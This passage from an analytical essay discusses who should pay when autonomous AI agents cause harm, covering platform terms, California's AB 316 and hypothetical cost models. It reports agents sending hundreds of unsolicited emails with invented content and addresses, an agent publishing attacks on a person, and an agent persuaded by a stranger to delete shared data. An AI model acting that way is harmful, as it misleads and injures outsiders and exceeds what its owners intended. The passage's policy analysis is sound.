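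The agents' contact with outsiders later caused problems. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) recounts that four Claude agents sent about 300 emails to NGOs and games journalists within two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors or inventions, though the agents had made up most of the addresses. In December, Sage told its agents to "do random acts of kindness", and they sent hundreds of thank-you emails to software developers and teachers. Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, received one on Christmas Day and responded furiously.

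Sage then added a line to the agents' prompt telling them not to send unsolicited email, and repeated the instruction in a message. The agents were still able to email anyone because they kept their Google accounts. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains that agents receive a prompt at the start of each session and condense their memories when these grow too long. A rule in the prompt was therefore less likely to disappear than one given only in chat.

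Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, reported that the agents were following the new rule, but he reported this almost immediately, so it is weak evidence that the rule would last. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), complaints from recipients led the agents to write guidance on consent and build a prototype that let people opt in to receiving kindness. The agents kept pursuing their goal under the limit, but a strict ban on unsolicited email would hinder other goals. For example, an agent organising an event, one of Sage's examples, may need to write to a venue that has never heard of it.

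Willison argues that a person should have reviewed any email to a stranger. At one minute each, reviewing 300 emails would have taken Sage five hours. Most of the addresses were made up, so fewer than 150 emails could have arrived, and reading those would have taken the recipients less than two and a half hours in total. On these figures, review would have taken more time than it saved. But it would also have caught some of the errors, and Pike's complaint was not about lost time.

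Legal liability would have done little here, because almost nobody would sue over one unwanted email. Sage changed its behaviour because of complaints instead, but some of them were misdirected. The emails carried the name "Claude Opus 4.5", and Willison saw people blaming Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment.

### Terms that make owners responsible

A platform can also assign responsibility through its terms of service. Moltbook's original rules made agents responsible for what they posted and asked owners only to monitor them, according to AINews' *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*. An agent has no money, so under that rule alone a victim could not have collected damages from anyone.

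Days after Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, the site introduced new terms for agents' owners: "you are solely responsible for your AI agents and any actions or omissions". AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules* quotes another passage, under which owners are responsible whether their agents act "autonomously or otherwise".

These terms are a contract between Moltbook and its users. They can affect which of the two ultimately pays, but a third party never agreed to them and could still bring a claim against either. The terms are also a poor fit for some failures. For instance, it would be unfair to hold an owner solely responsible for anything an outsider posted with a token from Moltbook's exposed database.

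Even a court willing to hold owners liable could not always make them pay. Moltbook's minimum age is 13, and few 13-year-olds could cover a serious loss. Other owners are hard to find. AI Weirdness' *It's 11:00 pm. Do you know where your AI agent is* describes an agent that published attacks on a person. Someone claiming to run the agent came forward only after six days, and denied telling it to publish them.

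Meta has a partial answer to the second problem. TechRound quotes a Meta executive, Vishal Shah, on a registry where agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". The registry would make it easier for a victim to find the agent's owner, provided the operator checks owners' identities and shares them when someone has a genuine claim.

### What California's law removes

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed someone can no longer argue in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added this rule to the California Civil Code as section 1714.46.

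In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Assemblywoman Maggy Krell calls her bill a "simple but powerful guardrail". The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems more accurate because the law removes a defence without creating a new duty to pay. A victim still has to establish a basis for liability, usually negligence. In its analysis of the bill, the California Legislature (2025) restates the general rule that people answer for injuries caused by their lack of "ordinary care or skill".

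Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else is to blame. Foreseeability matters most for emergent behaviour. An owner cannot avoid liability by arguing that the agent decided to do it, but can argue, sometimes from the same facts, that no reasonable person would have expected agents to do this. In the case that AI Weirdness describes, the agent's instructions were not obviously hostile, so its owner might reasonably argue that the attacks were unforeseeable.

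The argument that an owner could not have foreseen the harm should weaken as evidence accumulates. Before *Agents of Chaos*, an owner might have been surprised that a stranger could talk an agent into wiping an email set-up, but an owner who gives an agent the same powers today has less reason to be. Publishing failures makes it easier to hold careless people responsible later, though the first person harmed by a new kind of group behaviour among agents still has a weak case.

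### One deletion and four possible defendants

OpenAI was the obvious company to hold responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, because it trained the models, ran the test and owned the agents. On most shared platforms, different parties hold these roles.

Suppose a delivery company keeps its schedule on the invented vegetable market's platform but has no agent there. A stranger persuades one restaurant's agent to delete the schedule. The vans miss their rounds, and the delivery company loses $10,000. Under California's rules, its possible claims might look like this:

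| Party | What it controlled | Main ground for a claim | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | The request | Deliberate harm | Denies sending it |
| Owner (the restaurant) | The agent's permissions | Lack of ordinary care | Could not have foreseen the request |
| Operator (the market) | Who could delete which files | Lack of ordinary care | Others were more at fault |
| Developer | How the model responds to strangers | Defective design or lack of care | The owner gave the agent too much power |

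The stranger is the most clearly responsible, since the harm was deliberate. But they may be hard to find if they used a false name, and they may have no money.

Economists often describe ordinary care with a simple comparison. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < Δp × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, Δp is how much it reduces the chance of harm, and L is the size of the loss. Courts do not have to follow this formula, but it shows what the parties would argue about. If removing the agent's power to delete shared files costs the restaurant $150 a year in inconvenience and cuts the annual risk of a $10,000 loss by two percentage points, the precaution is worth $200 and the restaurant was careless to omit it. If it cuts the risk by only one point, it is worth $100, and the restaurant was not careless.

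The operator has a harder time explaining why a restaurant's agent could delete another company's schedule, since one permission setting would have prevented the loss however badly the agent performed. Yet it is unclear whether the new California section covers an operator that only hosts other people's agents, because such an operator may not have "developed, modified, or used" any AI. The victim could still sue the operator for negligence.

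Shapira and colleagues cite legal scholars who would use product liability, the law on defective goods, against the developer. A court would have to accept that the model is a product and that its tendency to obey strangers is a defect. The developer could reply that no safer design was available, because no known model reliably distinguishes an owner's instructions from a stranger's. That reply is weaker if the developer knew of the problem and did not warn its customers.

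The same scholars suggest making companies give up profits they made unjustly at others' expense. This would work well against a developer that profited from the same harm thousands of times. It would barely help here, because the developer probably earned a few cents from the conversation that led to the deletion.

OpenClaw's makers are a fifth possible defendant. They wrote the software that connects the model to files and email, but they did not train the model. An owner who has changed that software may also have "modified" the system, which makes it harder to say whose design failed.

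### Where the loss stays with the victim

Suppose a court assigns 60% of the fault for the delivery company's $10,000 loss to the stranger, 20% to the restaurant, 15% to the market and 5% to the developer. If each party pays only its own share and nobody can find the stranger, the company recovers $4,000 and bears the other $6,000. If the law instead lets the company collect the full amount from any party at fault, the market might have to pay all $10,000 even though it was only 15% at fault.

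The victim is worst off when the stranger has vanished and everyone else took ordinary care. Removing the remaining risk would have cost each of them more than it was worth. In that case nobody clearly owes the victim anything, so a company that gained nothing from the agents pays for the accident.

Responsibility is harder still to assign when many agents cause harm together. If 50 agents each make a small, permitted change to the schedule and the resulting schedule makes no sense, perhaps none of their owners was careless. California's new section does not help much, since no defendant needs the excuse that an agent acted autonomously. The victim's best claim is probably against the market's operator, because only the operator could have seen all 50 changes, but the victim would have to show that the operator should have been looking for such a pattern.

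### Making owners pay, or operators

Strict liability would close some of these gaps by making one party pay for harm even if that party was careful. *Moltbook and the AI Alignment Problem* argues that a person should be legally responsible for an AI's actions, because society could then use the legal methods it already has for people. Which person is held responsible affects how much freedom agents get.

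Suppose the vegetable market can let agents read shared records, edit their owners' records, or edit any record. The figures below are invented yearly totals, compared with read-only access.

| What agents may do | Owners gain | Operator gains in fees | Outsiders lose | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read records | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Edit their owners' records | $60,000 | $6,000 | $10,000 | $56,000 |
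| Edit any record | $80,000 | $8,000 | $50,000 | $38,000 |

Letting agents edit only their owners' records is best overall. But if nobody has to compensate outsiders, both the owners and the operator prefer to let them edit everything.

With strict owner liability, the owners keep $50,000 under the middle option and $30,000 under the loosest, so they choose the middle one. This depends on victims being able to find them and collect. If owners expect to pay only a share s of the losses, the middle option is better for them when

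60,000 − 10,000s > 80,000 − 50,000s

which requires s to be above one half. If more than half of the losses go unpaid, because owners are anonymous or broke, they will again give their agents too much freedom. Strict owner liability would at least discourage people from registering dozens of agents that they have no intention of supervising.

The best objection is that owners would pay for failures they have little power to prevent. *Surprise, the One Being Ripped Off by Your AI Agent Is You*, published by Tech Policy Press, warns that agents carry out "instructions you did not give them". An owner can restrict an agent's permissions but cannot retrain its model or repair the platform. The objection is strong when the platform is at fault, but weaker in cases like Ash's, where the owner chose to give an agent broad powers. Insurance could protect careful owners from ruin, though insurers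 would need data on how often agents cause losses.

Owner liability also gives the operator little reason to improve shared guardrails. Suppose the operator could add an undo button to the market for $3,000 a year, reducing outsiders' losses under the middle option from $10,000 to $2,000. The owners would save $8,000, but the operator would pay for the button. The owners could agree to share the cost through higher fees, but each would prefer the others to pay.

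Strict operator liability creates the opposite problem by making the operator too cautious. Without an undo button, the operator would earn $6,000 from the middle option, letting agents edit their owners' records, but pay $10,000 in compensation. It therefore allows agents only to read records, and $56,000 of overall gain is lost. With the button, compensation falls to $2,000. After paying $3,000 for the button, the operator keeps $1,000 of its $6,000, so it has a reason to allow the edits. Liability can therefore lead an operator to build a guardrail that lets it give agents more freedom.

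The best objection to operator liability is that the operator pays for all the harm but receives only a small part of the benefit. If the undo button cost $5,000 instead, the operator would lose money on the middle option and go back to banning edits, although that middle option would still be worth $59,000 overall. Higher fees could solve this by passing some of the owners' gain to the operator, unless owners moved to a rival market outside the law's reach. The operator would be most likely to ban unfamiliar group behaviour, because it cannot set a fee for a risk it cannot estimate and loses little by banning the behaviour.

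Operator liability could make owners careless too, since someone else would pay for their mistakes. It is also hard to prove, because the operator often holds the records that would show what went wrong. The dishonest host in CoordX World deleted such records. A shared system without a central host avoids that danger but leaves the victim without an obvious operator to sue.

A rule that combines the two approaches could avoid the worst problems of each. Owners would answer for the permissions they give their agents, and the operator would answer for what the platform lets one user's agent do to other people's data. The operator would also pay when it could not identify an owner able to cover the loss, which would give it a reason to verify owners or require a deposit. An anonymous hobbyist might then need to pay a bond or accept an agent with fewer powers. This rule would have done little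 for the people who received Ash's false warning, because no single operator controls email.
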